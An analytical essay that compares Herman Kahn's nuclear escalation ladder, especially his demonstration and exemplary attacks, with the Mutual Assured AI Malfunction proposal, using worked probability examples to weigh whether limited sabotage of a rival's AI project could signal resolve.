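# Herman Kahn's demonstration and exemplary attacks, and limited sabotage as a signal in the AI race

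## Kahn's demonstration and exemplary attacks

Herman Kahn (1922–1983) was an American physicist and mathematician who became one of the best-known nuclear strategists of the Cold War while working at the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the US Air Force. His book *On Escalation* (1965) describes how a crisis between two nuclear powers could worsen, using a ladder of 44 rungs. Rungs 26 to 31, which Kahn called "exemplary central attacks", are mostly limited nuclear strikes on the opponent's homeland that aim to coerce it without fighting a war for victory. Defenders of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a 2025 proposal under which states would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance, argue that early, limited attacks could send a similar message.

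### The ladder

Kahn developed the material in *On Escalation* in briefings to military and civilian experts, according to the publisher's summary. Rung 1 of his escalation ladder is an "ostensible crisis", in which the threats are not quite believable. Rung 44 is "spasm war", in which a state fires its whole arsenal. Rosenblatt (1965), in *On War and Violence, Real and Abstract*, counted six thresholds that divide the rungs into seven groups. The groups are listed below as they appear in the Baloogan Campaign wiki's *Kahn's Escalation Ladder*, which transcribes Kahn's rung descriptions. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books placed the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at rung 9.

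| Rungs | Kahn's group | Line that a state crosses to enter it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Subcrisis manoeuvring | None |
| 4–9 | Traditional crises | Rocking the nuclear boat |
| 10–20 | Intense crises | Nuclear war becomes believable |
| 21–25 | Bizarre crises | Deliberate use of nuclear weapons |
| 26–31 | Exemplary central attacks | Attack on the homeland |
| 32–38 | Military central wars | All-out war, with civilians spared where possible |
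| 39–44 | Civilian central wars | Cities as regular targets |

Kahn called the ladder a "scenario generator", a device for inventing plausible paths from a minor dispute to some kind of aftermath, and did not offer it as a forecast. On page 37 of the book, extracted in Wohlstetter's *Herman Kahn* (2010), he says that none of these paths are "necessarily or inexorably to be followed". He also suggested a second metaphor, a department store with seven floors, where leaders step out of the lift at a floor and choose among the options there. The 2010 reissue of Kahn's *On Escalation* lists a chapter on the defects of the ladder metaphor.

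### Deterrence, resolve and costly signals

To deter an opponent is to persuade it not to do something. A state can deter by denial, which means making the act fail, or by punishment, which means imposing harm that outweighs the act's benefit. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the economist Thomas Schelling drew a closely related distinction between force and bargaining. He observed that a strong enough country can take, keep or disable some things by force, whatever the enemy wants. For everything else it has to bargain, which means getting the enemy to prefer an outcome that it can accept itself.

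A threat to punish works only if the opponent believes it. In *The Art of Commitment*, another chapter of the same book, Schelling remarks that nobody doubts that American troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt that those troops would defend France. The doubt concerns resolve, a state's willingness to accept losses and risks to get its way. Because any government can claim to have resolve, observers look for costly signals, which are acts that a less resolved state would be unlikely to take.

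An example with invented numbers shows how such a signal works. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its opponent is resolved, and that a resolved state would carry out a certain strike 60 per cent of the time and an irresolute one 5 per cent of the time. On seeing the strike, the observer should raise its estimate to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.035), or about 84 per cent. If irresolute states would strike half the time, the estimate would rise only to 34 per cent. How far the estimate moves depends on how differently the two kinds of state would behave, not on the size of the explosion.

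*The Concept of Escalation* (Kahn, 1970), a reprint of the book's opening argument, argues that in a typical limited conflict either side could win by trying harder if the other did not match the effort. The extra effort would often be small compared with the prize. States usually hold back because they fear that the opponent will react, or overreact, so Kahn described escalation as a "competition in risk-taking". On this view, even a nearly harmless strike can be a costly signal, because the attacker has accepted the chance of a terrible reply.

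### Rungs 26 to 31

Rung 26 is the demonstration attack on the "zone of interior", the military term for a country's home territory. Kahn's example targets are an isolated mountain top and an empty desert. He put "harmless" in quotation marks because the attack does dramatic and unmistakable damage, "if only to the topography". Such a strike need not kill anyone or weaken the opponent's forces, but Kahn ranked it above local nuclear war. Krepon (2009), in *Herman Kahn*, lists eight factors by which Kahn gauged the degree of escalation, including damage, provocation, broken precedents, the apparent closeness of all-out war, and "committal", which covers both resolve and recklessness. A nuclear explosion in an empty desert would rate low on damage and high on most of the other factors.

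Because such an attack shows both resolve and recklessness, the opponent learns that the attacker will run a grave risk but cannot easily tell whether the attacker weighed that risk first. Kahn thought this uncertainty could even help the attacker. On page 57, he uses the label "rationality of irrationality" for tactics in which a state gains by acting irrationally or by being expected to.

At rung 27, the exemplary attack on military targets, the attacker starts to destroy parts of the other side's weapons systems while taking care to limit the harm to anything nearby. One possible aim, according to Kahn, is psychological pressure. Another is to do serious harm to the defender's fighting power by hitting "leverage targets", presumably the few whose loss would weaken a much larger force. Psychological pressure belongs with punishment because it works through the defender's fear of what comes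 next, while destroying forces is closer to denial because it works even if the defender isn't intimidated.

The two may look identical to the defender. It can still back down if it takes the strike for a warning, but if it thinks a disarming campaign has begun, it has a reason to fire its remaining weapons before it loses them. Kahn knew this danger well. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), which Wohlstetter also excerpts, he reported that almost all experts on the Soviet Union agreed that Moscow might strike if it believed an American attack was coming.

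At rung 28, the target is property. Kahn names bridges, dams and gaseous diffusion plants, which enrich uranium, as suitably expensive targets. A more dangerous version would be a limited attack on cities, presumably after warning and evacuation, so that it destroyed buildings without killing people.

At rung 29, the exemplary attack is on the population itself. Kahn wrote that in any crisis of the mid-1960s, such an attack would probably stand much higher on the ladder. He placed it at 29 because he supposed that the "balance of terror", in which each side can destroy the other, might become so stable that even this attack would not set off an all-out war. The numbering therefore depends on how secure governments believe mutual deterrence to be. The groups of rungs are also less tidy than their titles suggest, since attacks on cities and people appear here, ten rungs below where states cross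 the "no-city" threshold.

Rung 30 is near-complete evacuation, which involves no attack. Large-scale war has begun or is about to, and each side evacuates its cities if it can, leaving 5 to 10 per cent of the population behind for essential work. Kahn placed smaller evacuations lower on the ladder, of about 20 per cent at rung 17 and about 70 per cent at rung 25. He said that a government might order the smallest for bargaining, for prudence or for both. The motive for the largest would be ambiguous in the same way, since a government that has moved its people out of danger is also in a better position to make threats.

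The group ends with reciprocal reprisals at rung 31, which Kahn described as a war of "almost pure resolve". The two sides trade blows, which may be purely symbolic or more destructive. Kahn reported that many strategists expected this to become a standard tactic once leaders judged the balance of terror to be almost absolute. Even if neither side can disarm the other, each can still try to outlast it.

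### The homeland boundary

The line between "homeland" and "not-homeland" separates these rungs from the local nuclear wars below them. An article in Georgetown Security Studies Review lists it as the "central sanctuary" threshold. Kahn called it salient, meaning that it stands out without explanation, and warned that crossing it would open the way to large-scale violence.

Enemies who cannot negotiate can keep to a limit of this kind because it is simple. Schelling's example, which appears in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, is poison gas. A limit of "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and in what circumstances, which "no gas" avoids. "No attacks on the homeland" has much the same advantage over "only small attacks on the homeland". On page 95, Kahn grants that other easily recognised limits exist, but says that once a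 war has started none is as clear, as customary or as charged with emotion as the line between using nuclear weapons and not using them. Two states that reach rung 26 have normally crossed that line already.

The boundary explains how a strike on an empty desert is supposed to change an opponent's mind. Before the strike, the opponent may assume that its own territory is safe because an attack there would be too dangerous for the attacker. Afterwards it can no longer rely on that assumption and has to take the threat of a worse attack more seriously. It also still has nearly everything it had before, so it has a great deal to save by giving way. Kahn made a similar point about larger wars. He wrote on pages 160 and 161 that a state that strikes first would probably want to spare the enemy's civilians at the outset, partly to avoid provoking retaliation and partly "to preserve hostages".

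The message depends on the strike looking small. Kahn noted that even a thin missile defence could raise the threshold for exemplary attacks, presumably because an attacker that cannot count on one missile getting through has to send several. He also believed that two or three uses of nuclear weapons would weaken the nuclear threshold, and that uncontrolled escalation was more likely after a later use than after the first. He added, on page 133, that it is seldom possible to restore conventions once someone has shattered them. If the homeland boundary behaves in the same way, a demonstration attack weakens the taboo that gives it force, so a second attack would send a weaker message and carry a greater risk of escalation.

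### Rungs 18, 19 and 33

Three other rungs are easy to confuse with these attacks. At rung 18, the spectacular show of force, a state uses major weapons in a way that does "no obvious damage" but looks determined, menacing or reckless. The state may want to punish an earlier act, set a precedent against an expected one, or frighten the enemy into backing down. A demonstration attack could serve all of these aims, but it leaves a crater in the opponent's country.

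Rung 19, the "justifiable" counterforce attack (one aimed at military forces), comes closest to rung 27. Kahn defined it as limited enough to seem a reasonable response to provocation, yet able to degrade the opponent's military capability, prestige or morale, perhaps decisively. It sits eight rungs lower because the victim, or at least onlookers, can connect the attack to something the victim did. Kahn wrote that almost every analyst agreed the first use of nuclear weapons would be meant more to warn, bargain or punish than to destroy forces, with the possible exception of tactics like those at rung 19.

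Rung 33 is the slow-motion war against property, which Kahn also called a "war of resolve". Each side destroys the other's property in turn until one gives in. If the exchanges are few and their purposes limited, Kahn counts them as the reciprocal reprisals of rung 31. This does not fit well with his description of rung 31 as "more or less continual" exchanges, and a government in the middle of such an exchange might have trouble telling which rung it was on.

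### The objection from rational control

All of this assumes that a state hit by a nuclear strike will work out what the strike meant. Krepon considers the Cold War literature on escalation deeply flawed because it relied on rational choice, which "might well be in short supply" once a state had crossed the nuclear threshold. He adds that the theory presumed Soviet commanders would respect Kahn's rungs, an assumption that turned out after the Cold War to be badly mistaken.

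Rosenblatt had made a related point in 1965, noting that Kahn called force "rational" if it was under reasonable control, whether or not its aims were good. Such a model might suit a superpower confrontation over Berlin or Cuba. But in Vietnam, Washington was carefully defining its thresholds and raising the violence in subtle steps, while the other side was apparently not using the same scheme.

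Kahn's reply was more about fear than calm. He argued on page 99 that if most nuclear powers had reliable command systems and understood the tactics of controlled response, a nuclear exchange would more likely make everyone "extraordinarily cautious" than lead them to escalate blindly. As evidence he cited his own lecture audiences. When he asked what a president would do after a Soviet strike had obliterated New York City, most people in 1965 said he would get on the hot line to Moscow. Kahn believed that five years earlier, overwhelming majorities would have chosen massive retaliation. Answers given in a lecture hall are weak evidence of how a president who has just lost a city would act, but they do suggest that ideas about the normal response can change quickly.

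Historical evidence supports the reply more firmly. Brodie, in *Escalation and the Nuclear Option*, cited Soviet caution over Berlin and Cuba as a reason to think uncontrolled escalation less likely than many feared. The review essay *When the Fighting Has to Stop* (1967) observes that in a great many wars, perhaps most since the Middle Ages, at least one side could have done significantly more and chose not to. However, none of those belligerents was responding to a nuclear strike on its homeland, and Kahn conceded, on page 134, that nuclear war is so far outside experience that historical analogies are of limited use. He also warned, in a passage quoted in The New York Review of Books, that relying even on slow, rung-by-rung escalation is dangerous. He defended studying escalation anyway, because states will escalate whether or not anyone has thought about it and should know the risks.

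Krepon's point about the Soviet Union is harder to answer. Some Russian strategists do now think in terms of an escalation ladder. The NATO Defense College describes one that Andrei Kokoshin, a former secretary of Russia's Security Council, published in 2018, drawing on Kahn. It has ten steps instead of Kahn's 44, so even two governments that believed in ladders could disagree about how far a strike had escalated the conflict. The victim's caution also wouldn't prove that the strike had worked, because a government could hold its fire out of fear and still refuse the concession the attacker wanted.

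## The case that limited sabotage can signal resolve

In the AI race, an attacker would want a rival to concede by halting its most dangerous project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) as a way to achieve this. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state about to build superintelligence alone, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would threaten the survival of every other state, because it might either dominate them or lose control of the system. Under MAIM, rivals would sabotage the project before it got that far, and a government that expected this would have less reason to begin.

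The project they most want to deter is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. They imagine one AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. Even if the overall speed-up were only tenfold, a decade of progress would fit into a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI, examines the proposal in *Refining MAIM* and quotes Hendrycks's example of a red line, a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated research. Hendrycks expects that a recursion would take months and that rivals could notice and disrupt it.

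The argument so far describes deterrence by denial. On the signalling argument, attacks too small to stop a project might still matter if they change what the rival expects to happen next.

### The MAIM ladder

*Superintelligence Strategy* gives an example of an escalation ladder with five levels, separated by named thresholds. The lowest level is espionage against AI developers. Above the "covert sabotage" threshold, the attacker steals model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) or secretly interferes with training. Above the "overt sabotage" threshold come cyberattacks that openly disrupt data centres or the power plants that supply them. Above the "kinetic" threshold come physical strikes on the same kinds of target. Above the last threshold come broader hostilities, in which a state attacks many data centres or threatens assets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues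 call any attack on a rival's AI project a "maiming attack". They think physical strikes are probably unnecessary.

They want AI powers to clarify this ladder in advance, as nuclear rivals once mapped the steps towards a launch. Each side's readiness to attack should be common knowledge, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on an AI project for the start of a wider war. They would also put large data centres far from cities and use inspections to tell destabilising projects from ordinary consumer services. A government that loses an isolated data centre after a rival has objected to that project is more likely to understand why.

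Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a similar "Threat of Sabotage" world and accept that the threat alone could keep AI progress slow. But they do not favour it. They rate its risk of war as high and worry that it is stable only while states can monitor and sabotage one another's projects.

### Early attacks as messages

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to MAIM's critics, gives the fullest statement of the signalling argument. It supposes, for the sake of argument, that a rival is determined to pursue superintelligence no matter what. It argues that other states should then apply escalating interventions, which would communicate "rising discomfort" and show that they were willing to go further. They should also signal which situations would bring more severe sabotage. The rival would have to spend heavily on protection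 even if no attack came, leaving less for research. If it hardened its project anyway and dismissed demands for talks and transparency, the other states would have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions".

The exchange is more than a warning because the attacker learns something from it too. The attacker can also demand less than a complete halt. Hendrycks and Khoja want to tie threats of sabotage to especially risky methods, such as a recursion, to give developers a reason to choose safer ones. A government might accept that more readily than giving up advanced AI altogether.

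Critics object that MAIM lacks clear red lines. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion is one, and that deterrence can work without precise lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has taken down the US power grid to test that threshold. This is weak evidence that vague lines deter, since rivals may have had other reasons not to attack the grid. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that continuing talks would make vague lines clearer. If all other communication fails, they say, a rival can still learn from early escalations that it has crossed a line.

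Karl Mueller's chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) gives some reasons why a government might prefer limited sabotage to a public ultimatum. An explicit red line can make a threat more credible, but it also shows the opponent how far it can safely go. Leaders tend to dislike rigid commitments, and Mueller notes that American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out such threats over the past decade. A state that has already made a small attack has at least shown that it is willing to act. Mueller's chapter is about preventing attacks on AI projects, however, and he warns that small conflicts can grow into large ones.

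In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (December 2025), Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, collected arguments on both sides without endorsing all of them. The paper uses a scenario in which the United States leads and China considers sabotage. One objection is that the United States could enlarge its training runs little by little, so that China never faced an obvious moment to act. The counterargument is that China would probably begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, which would show where its red lines were and leave time to negotiate. Another objection is that the United States might think China was bluffing, because China has issued many "final warnings" that had little consequence. The counterargument is that escalating gradually could show that China was serious, without a jump from rhetoric to nuclear strikes.

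These counterarguments depend on different features of an attack. To reveal a red line, an attack mainly has to be easy to connect with whatever provoked it. To show that the attacker will defend that line, it has to be something a bluffing government would usually avoid. An attack that takes little effort and carries little risk could therefore reveal a red line clearly but be weak evidence that the attacker will defend it.

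An attack can also reveal what the attacker can do. In *Military Threats*, Slantchev lists this among the characteristics of military moves, along with their inherent cost and their effect on the distribution of power. A successful intrusion into a well-guarded AI project would be strong evidence of skill but weaker evidence of resolve, because a timid government may also employ excellent hackers.

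Delaney estimates about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to disempower it almost totally. If it did, he sees about a 60 per cent chance that China would carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and then about a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is roughly 25 per cent. These are one researcher's judgements, but they show that someone can take the signalling argument seriously and still expect MAIM to fail more often than not.

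### A numerical example

An example with invented numbers shows when a limited attack could change a government's decision. Suppose a government running an AI project thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its rival is resolved, meaning that the rival would stop the project by force if the government continued it. Continuing is worth 100 to the government if nobody opposes it and −150 if the rival stops it by force. Halting is worth 0.

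If *p* is the chance that the rival is resolved, the expected value of racing on is 100(1 − *p*) − 150*p*, or 100 − 250*p*. This is positive when *p* is below 40 per cent and negative above it. At the starting estimate of 30 per cent, racing on is worth 25, so the government continues.

Suppose that a resolved rival would make a visible limited attack 90 per cent of the time, and an unresolved one 20 per cent of the time. After such an attack, the estimate rises to 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.14), or about 66 per cent, and the government halts. Now suppose that the attack is covert and carries little risk, so that an unresolved rival would make it 80 per cent of the time and a resolved one still 90 per cent. The estimate reaches only 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.56), or about 33 per cent, and the government keeps racing.

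| Type of attack | Chance that a resolved state attacks | Chance that an unresolved state attacks | Estimate of resolve afterwards | Value of racing on | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible and limited | 90% | 20% | 66% | −65 | Halt |
| Cheap and covert | 90% | 80% | 33% | 19 | Race on |

With these payoffs, an attack changes the decision only if states that lack resolve would carry it out less than about 58 per cent of the time. Nobody knows the real figure for any kind of sabotage, but Delaney gives a reason to expect it to vary by kind. He regards cyberattacks as already normal in international affairs and physical strikes on civilian AI projects as far outside current norms. Governments do normal things for many reasons, so the victim can infer little from a normal attack about how far the attacker will go.

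Restraint also conveys information. If the government crosses a known red line and no visible attack follows, its estimate falls from 30 per cent to about 5 per cent. A state that has led its rival to expect an attack may therefore lose a lot of credibility by holding back.

The example can also represent gradual escalation. Suppose the government is more sceptical and starts with a 10 per cent estimate that the attacker is resolved. One visible attack raises the estimate to 33 per cent, which is not enough to make the government halt. A second attack with the same probabilities raises it to 69 per cent. This assumes an unresolved state that had attacked once would attack again only 20 per cent of the time. If the first attack had gone unpunished, such a state might well find the next one easier, and the second attack would then be weaker evidence of resolve.

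The payoffs matter as much as the probabilities. If being stopped by force were no worse for the government than halting, it would have no reason to halt, even if it were certain of the rival's resolve.

### Declared ladders and cheap signals

A signal does not always have to be expensive. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) models a defender that holds something a challenger wants. The defender can take a costly action, such as a military exercise, before the challenger decides whether to attack. Normally the action has to cost enough that a defender without resolve would not copy it.

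In the alternative model, the defender commits to a rule before it knows how resolved it will be. The rule sets which action it will take if it turns out to be resolved and which if it doesn't, but leaves it free to fight or back down later. The challenger then only has to tell the actions apart, so the defender can use the least burdensome one available. When high resolve is likely enough, the best rule reverses the usual meaning of the signal, so that a resolved defender does nothing and an unresolved one takes the burdensome action.

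If this carried over to MAIM, low-level sabotage could be informative even though it demands little of the state that carries it out. A state that sabotages a rival to preserve the balance of power is in roughly the defender's position, and a binding rule could stop an unresolved government from making the attacks that a resolved one makes. But MAIM's ladder isn't such a rule, because it ties responses to what the rival does, whereas the rule in the model ties signals to how much the signaller cares. A government could also publish a ladder and quietly ignore it. Sawada and colleagues suggest laws and automated systems as ways to make the commitment hold, but it is hard to imagine many governments binding themselves by law to sabotage a nuclear-armed rival. A declared ladder would probably do more to show where a state's red lines are than to prove that it would defend them.

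### The two ladders compared

Hendrycks and colleagues cite Kahn only for "thinking about the unthinkable", and neither Delaney nor Hendrycks and Khoja mention his exemplary attacks. A personal web page, *Navigating the Frontier Model Arms Race*, applies Kahn's 44 rungs to frontier AI but does not place sabotage among rungs 26 to 31. Matching MAIM's levels to those rungs is therefore an interpretation, and the attacks resemble each other more in purpose than in destructiveness.

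| MAIM level | Closest of Kahn's rungs | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | None | It gathers information and does no direct damage |
| Covert sabotage | 8, harassing acts of violence | It aims to slow a project more than to frighten a government |
| Overt cyberattacks | 28, attacks on property, in a mild form | The damage may be temporary |
| Physical strikes on data centres or power plants | 27 and 28, attacks on military targets and property | The weapons are not nuclear |
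| Broader hostilities | 31, reciprocal reprisals, if both sides trade limited blows | The level also includes large-scale attacks |

Covert sabotage fits poorly with Kahn's exemplary attacks, since a hidden operation is a strange way to send a message. Kahn also put it at rung 8, among the traditional crises and 18 rungs below the demonstration attack. The Baloogan Campaign wiki's transcription of rung 8 describes a state harassing, confusing or weakening its opponent through "clandestine or unattributed channels", among other means. Hendrycks and colleagues compare their covert level to Stuxnet, the hidden cyber operation against Iran's nuclear programme.

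A physical strike on a data centre matches Kahn's examples much better. Like the gaseous diffusion plants Kahn named at rung 28, a data centre is valuable both as property and as a source of future power. If the attacker chose it because its loss would cripple a much larger project, it would also resemble the "leverage targets" of rung 27. The victim would then have the same trouble telling a warning from the start of a disarming campaign.

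Rung 31 describes an exchange between two sides, while MAIM's levels describe what one attacker does. Two states that kept sabotaging each other's projects could reach something like reciprocal reprisals through cyberattacks alone, well before broader hostilities.

MAIM has no equivalent of rung 26, a harmless demonstration, because every maiming attack on its ladder takes something from the rival's project or damages it. Building data centres in remote places would put fewer people in danger, but a strike would still destroy something its owner wanted. The nearest equivalent might be an open intrusion that left everything intact. That would demonstrate skill, but it would carry little of the risk of nuclear war that makes Kahn's explosion in an empty desert a show of resolve.

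Some of MAIM's defenders might prefer to compare sabotage with rung 19, the "justifiable" attack. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war, which would make sabotage proportionate self-defence. They concede that most people do not yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation. Until that view changes, the sabotaged state is likely to see the sabotage as the provocation.

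Kahn's exemplary attacks also come after states have begun using nuclear weapons, whereas a MAIM strike could cross the homeland boundary with conventional weapons. That makes the strike easier to carry out and probably less frightening. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) leaves open how escalatory an attack on AI infrastructure would be, and adds that states' red lines on AI are unclear. Of MAIM's four thresholds, the kinetic one is the most like Kahn's homeland boundary, because "no physical strikes" is a similarly simple rule. The line between covert and overt sabotage is harder to use as a boundary, since it can depend on what the victim detects.

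## The case that limited sabotage would fail as a signal

### Attribution

Whether the victim can identify its attacker also depends on what it detects. Kahn's exemplary attacks leave little doubt about who is responsible, because few states could explode a nuclear weapon on an opponent's territory. Many of MAIM's lower-level attacks would leave few traces. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney list the difficulty of attribution as one way AI deterrence differs from nuclear deterrence, and they expect AI to make attribution harder. For example, an advanced system could imitate another country's coding style and patterns of communication.

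Karl Mueller, in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks no state could bomb American AI facilities anonymously, since US sensors would detect the attack and very few states could carry it out. Smaller operations might stay hidden, though he expects them to achieve less. In another chapter, James Fearon points out that when a system fails, its owner may not know whether an enemy or an internal fault caused the failure. Engineers who blame a spoiled training run on their own mistake will fix it and carry on, without learning anything about the saboteur's resolve.

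Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage can deter a project whoever the saboteur is. This is a sound defence of deterrence by denial, since a government deciding whether to fund a project cares about the chance that it will fail, and a hidden saboteur raises that chance as much as an open one. Uncertainty might even strengthen the deterrent. Delaney suggests that China could tamper with American training runs, or merely claim to have done so, and leave the United States unable to trust its own models for military work.

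The reply does not show that sabotage would work as a signal, because a victim that cannot identify the attacker doesn't know whose resolve it has seen or whom to negotiate with. In a two-country race the victim might guess who attacked, but Delaney notes that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American projects, because it cannot otherwise compete in AI.

In the earlier example, a government starts with a 30 per cent estimate that its rival is resolved and raises it to 66 per cent after a visible attack. If there were an even chance that an accident or a third country would have caused the same damage anyway, the government would expect to see such damage 95 per cent of the time if its rival were resolved and 60 per cent of the time if it were not. Its estimate would rise only to about 40 per cent, roughly the point at which it is indifferent between halting and racing on.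 The attacker could remove the doubt by admitting the attack, even in private, but it would lose the deniability that made covert sabotage attractive.

### The cost of halting

Even a victim that knows exactly who attacked it may see no advantage in giving way. In a 2025 passage quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr argue that halting AI development would leave a state essentially as badly off as a maiming attack would, since it loses the programme either way.

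The worked example assumed that halting was worth 0 to the government, racing on unopposed 100, and being stopped by force −150. The table varies only the value of halting. The last column assumes that resolved states make the attack 90 per cent of the time, and shows the highest rate at which unresolved states could make the same attack while it remained convincing.

| Value of halting | Confidence in the rival's resolve needed to halt | Highest rate of attack by unresolved states |
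|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 58% |
| −50 | 60% | 26% |
| −100 | 80% | 10% |
| −150 | The government never gains by halting | None |

At −50, the visible attack still works, but only narrowly, since it raises the estimate to 66 per cent and the government needs 60. At −100, it fails. At −150, Rehman and his colleagues are right, and no signal of resolve can give the government a reason to stop.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that the threat of delay is unlikely to deter leaders who believe that superintelligence would bring either permanent security or subjugation by a rival. It concludes that MAIM would probably have to threaten wider punishment, which is more likely to escalate out of control. But MIRI also notes that leaders are often averse to risk, and that a high chance of losing an enormous investment might deter them even if the average payoff favoured racing.

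Halting is also much worse for the United States if China continues its own AI projects. Delaney expects that the United States would escalate if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead itself. But he thinks that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably accept limits on its own development in return for an American slowdown. Under such a deal, the United States would give up its lead but keep its relative security, so the value of halting might be close to 0.

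### The assurance dilemma

The victim also has to believe that the attacks will end if it complies. The political scientist Reid Pauly calls this problem of coercion the "assurance dilemma" in a 2024 article, *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*. Mueller, in a chapter in Kreps and colleagues, cites Pauly's article in warning that promises, like threats, can lack credibility.

The victim of AI sabotage has particular reasons to doubt that complying would end the attacks. A rival in the same race benefits from every extra month of delay, whether or not the victim has complied. The rival may also be unable to confirm that the victim has stopped its project. Wildeford and Delaney warn that even if the United States and China agreed to slow down, each might struggle to verify that the other was complying. An attacker could therefore sincerely promise to stop and still carry on, because it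 suspected that the project had moved elsewhere.

Even a little doubt about whether halting would end the attacks can make the signal fail. Suppose that halting is worth −50 to a government if the attacks then end, and −150 if the rival keeps attacking. Suppose also that, after the visible attack, the government is 66 per cent confident that its rival is resolved. It will still race on if it sees more than about a 22 per cent chance that a resolved rival would keep attacking after a halt.

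More attacks might not help. Each one gives the targeted government further evidence that its rival is resolved, which makes continuing to race look worse. But each may also persuade the government that the rival means to cripple its AI industry even if it halts, which makes halting look worse too. Mueller suggests that promises work best when the benefits are continuous and depend on good behaviour. The rival might follow this advice by suspending its own most advanced work for as long as the government did the same.

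### Steering a rival towards safer methods

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM would still be useful if its threats only steered a rival away from the riskiest methods. This narrower demand needs a much less convincing signal than a demand for a complete halt. Suppose that giving up the recursion while continuing ordinary research is worth 20 to the government, because it keeps most of the commercial benefits. The government will then give up the recursion once it is 32 per cent confident that its rival is resolved. Even the cheap, covert attack, which raised the estimate only to about 33 per cent, would be just enough.

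A government may not be able to give up the dangerous part of AI research and keep the rest. MIRI points out that AI capabilities tend to advance together, so a model that is better at programming is probably better at AI research too. Permitted software work could differ very little from forbidden work on recursive self-improvement. If so, a rival might not believe the government had changed course unless it also gave up much of its ordinary research, which would bring its losses closer to those of a complete halt.

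### The rook and the queen

A costly signal also has to hurt the state that sends it. A footnote about retaliation in kind in Mueller's chapter in Kreps and colleagues gives reason to doubt that limited sabotage would. Mueller writes that a state losing the race might be quite willing to trade "its rook for an opponent's queen", accepting a smaller loss to inflict a larger one.

If one country leads another by 12 months, the laggard might sabotage the leader's main project and set it back eight months. The leader might then retaliate against the laggard's smaller programme and set it back four. The lead would have shrunk to eight months, leaving the laggard better off in the race even after the full reprisal. The laggard might make this attack just to catch up, even if it were unwilling to accept a net loss, so the leader would learn little about how far its rival would go.

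Kahn saw reciprocal reprisals as a contest of almost pure resolve. An exchange of sabotage differs because each attack on an AI project also changes the sides' positions in the race. If the leading side stops retaliating, it may have lost its resolve or noticed that the exchange favours its rival.

Some evidence from simulations suggests that such exchanges might not force anyone to concede. MIRI describes two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which players representing the United States and China commonly used covert sabotage against each other. Both sides kept developing AI, but more slowly. MIRI calls the sample limited, and players in a game do not face real wars or voters. Still, the players seem to have treated sabotage as an ongoing burden of the race rather than a reason to leave it.

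The leader could make the exchange less attractive by threatening to do more than retaliate in kind. Mueller thinks effective punishment would probably have to go beyond damaging the attacker's AI sector, although the attacker may doubt that the leader would escalate that far. The more the attacker believes the threat, the better its attack works as a signal, because it is risking something it cannot recover by catching up. The rook-for-queen problem is therefore most serious for small attacks that both sides expect to stay within the AI sector.

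### Unclear red lines

A victim has to know which behaviour provoked an attack before it can change that behaviour. Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI development has no equivalent of a nuclear launch, an unmistakable event that calls for a response. MIRI adds that developers often cannot predict what their next model will be able to do, and that a model's capabilities can grow considerably after its initial training. A government whose data centre was attacked might have to guess whether the reason was a new training run, a large chip order or a recent military contract.

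The attacker could also misread what it saw. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines that the United States notices China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is racing ahead, when China is actually preparing a national cloud computing service. If the United States responded with sabotage, it would be warning China about something China was not doing, and Chinese leaders might reasonably decide that the stated reason was a pretext.

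Arnold thinks MAIM relies too heavily on chips, computing power and data centres as signs of progress, and too little on new algorithms and more efficient ways of learning from data. His example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek built it with much less money and infrastructure than American frontier models needed, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Secrecy and deliberate disinformation would make states more likely to misjudge a rival's progress. More intensive spying could help, but Arnold warns that it could also raise tensions, because access that reveals a rival's progress can also be used to steal its research.

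A government can also misread its rival's restraint if the rival often fails to detect what it does. In the worked example, the government cut its estimate of its rival's resolve from 30 to about 5 per cent when it crossed a known red line and no attack followed. If the rival detects only half of such crossings, the estimate should fall only to about 21 per cent. A government that overrated its rival's spies would mistake the rival's ignorance for timidity and push on. It could also mistake patience for timidity if the rival saw everything and was content to wait. Mueller's chapter in Kreps and colleagues suggests that China might let the United States reach advanced AI first, expecting to copy the technology and put it to better use.

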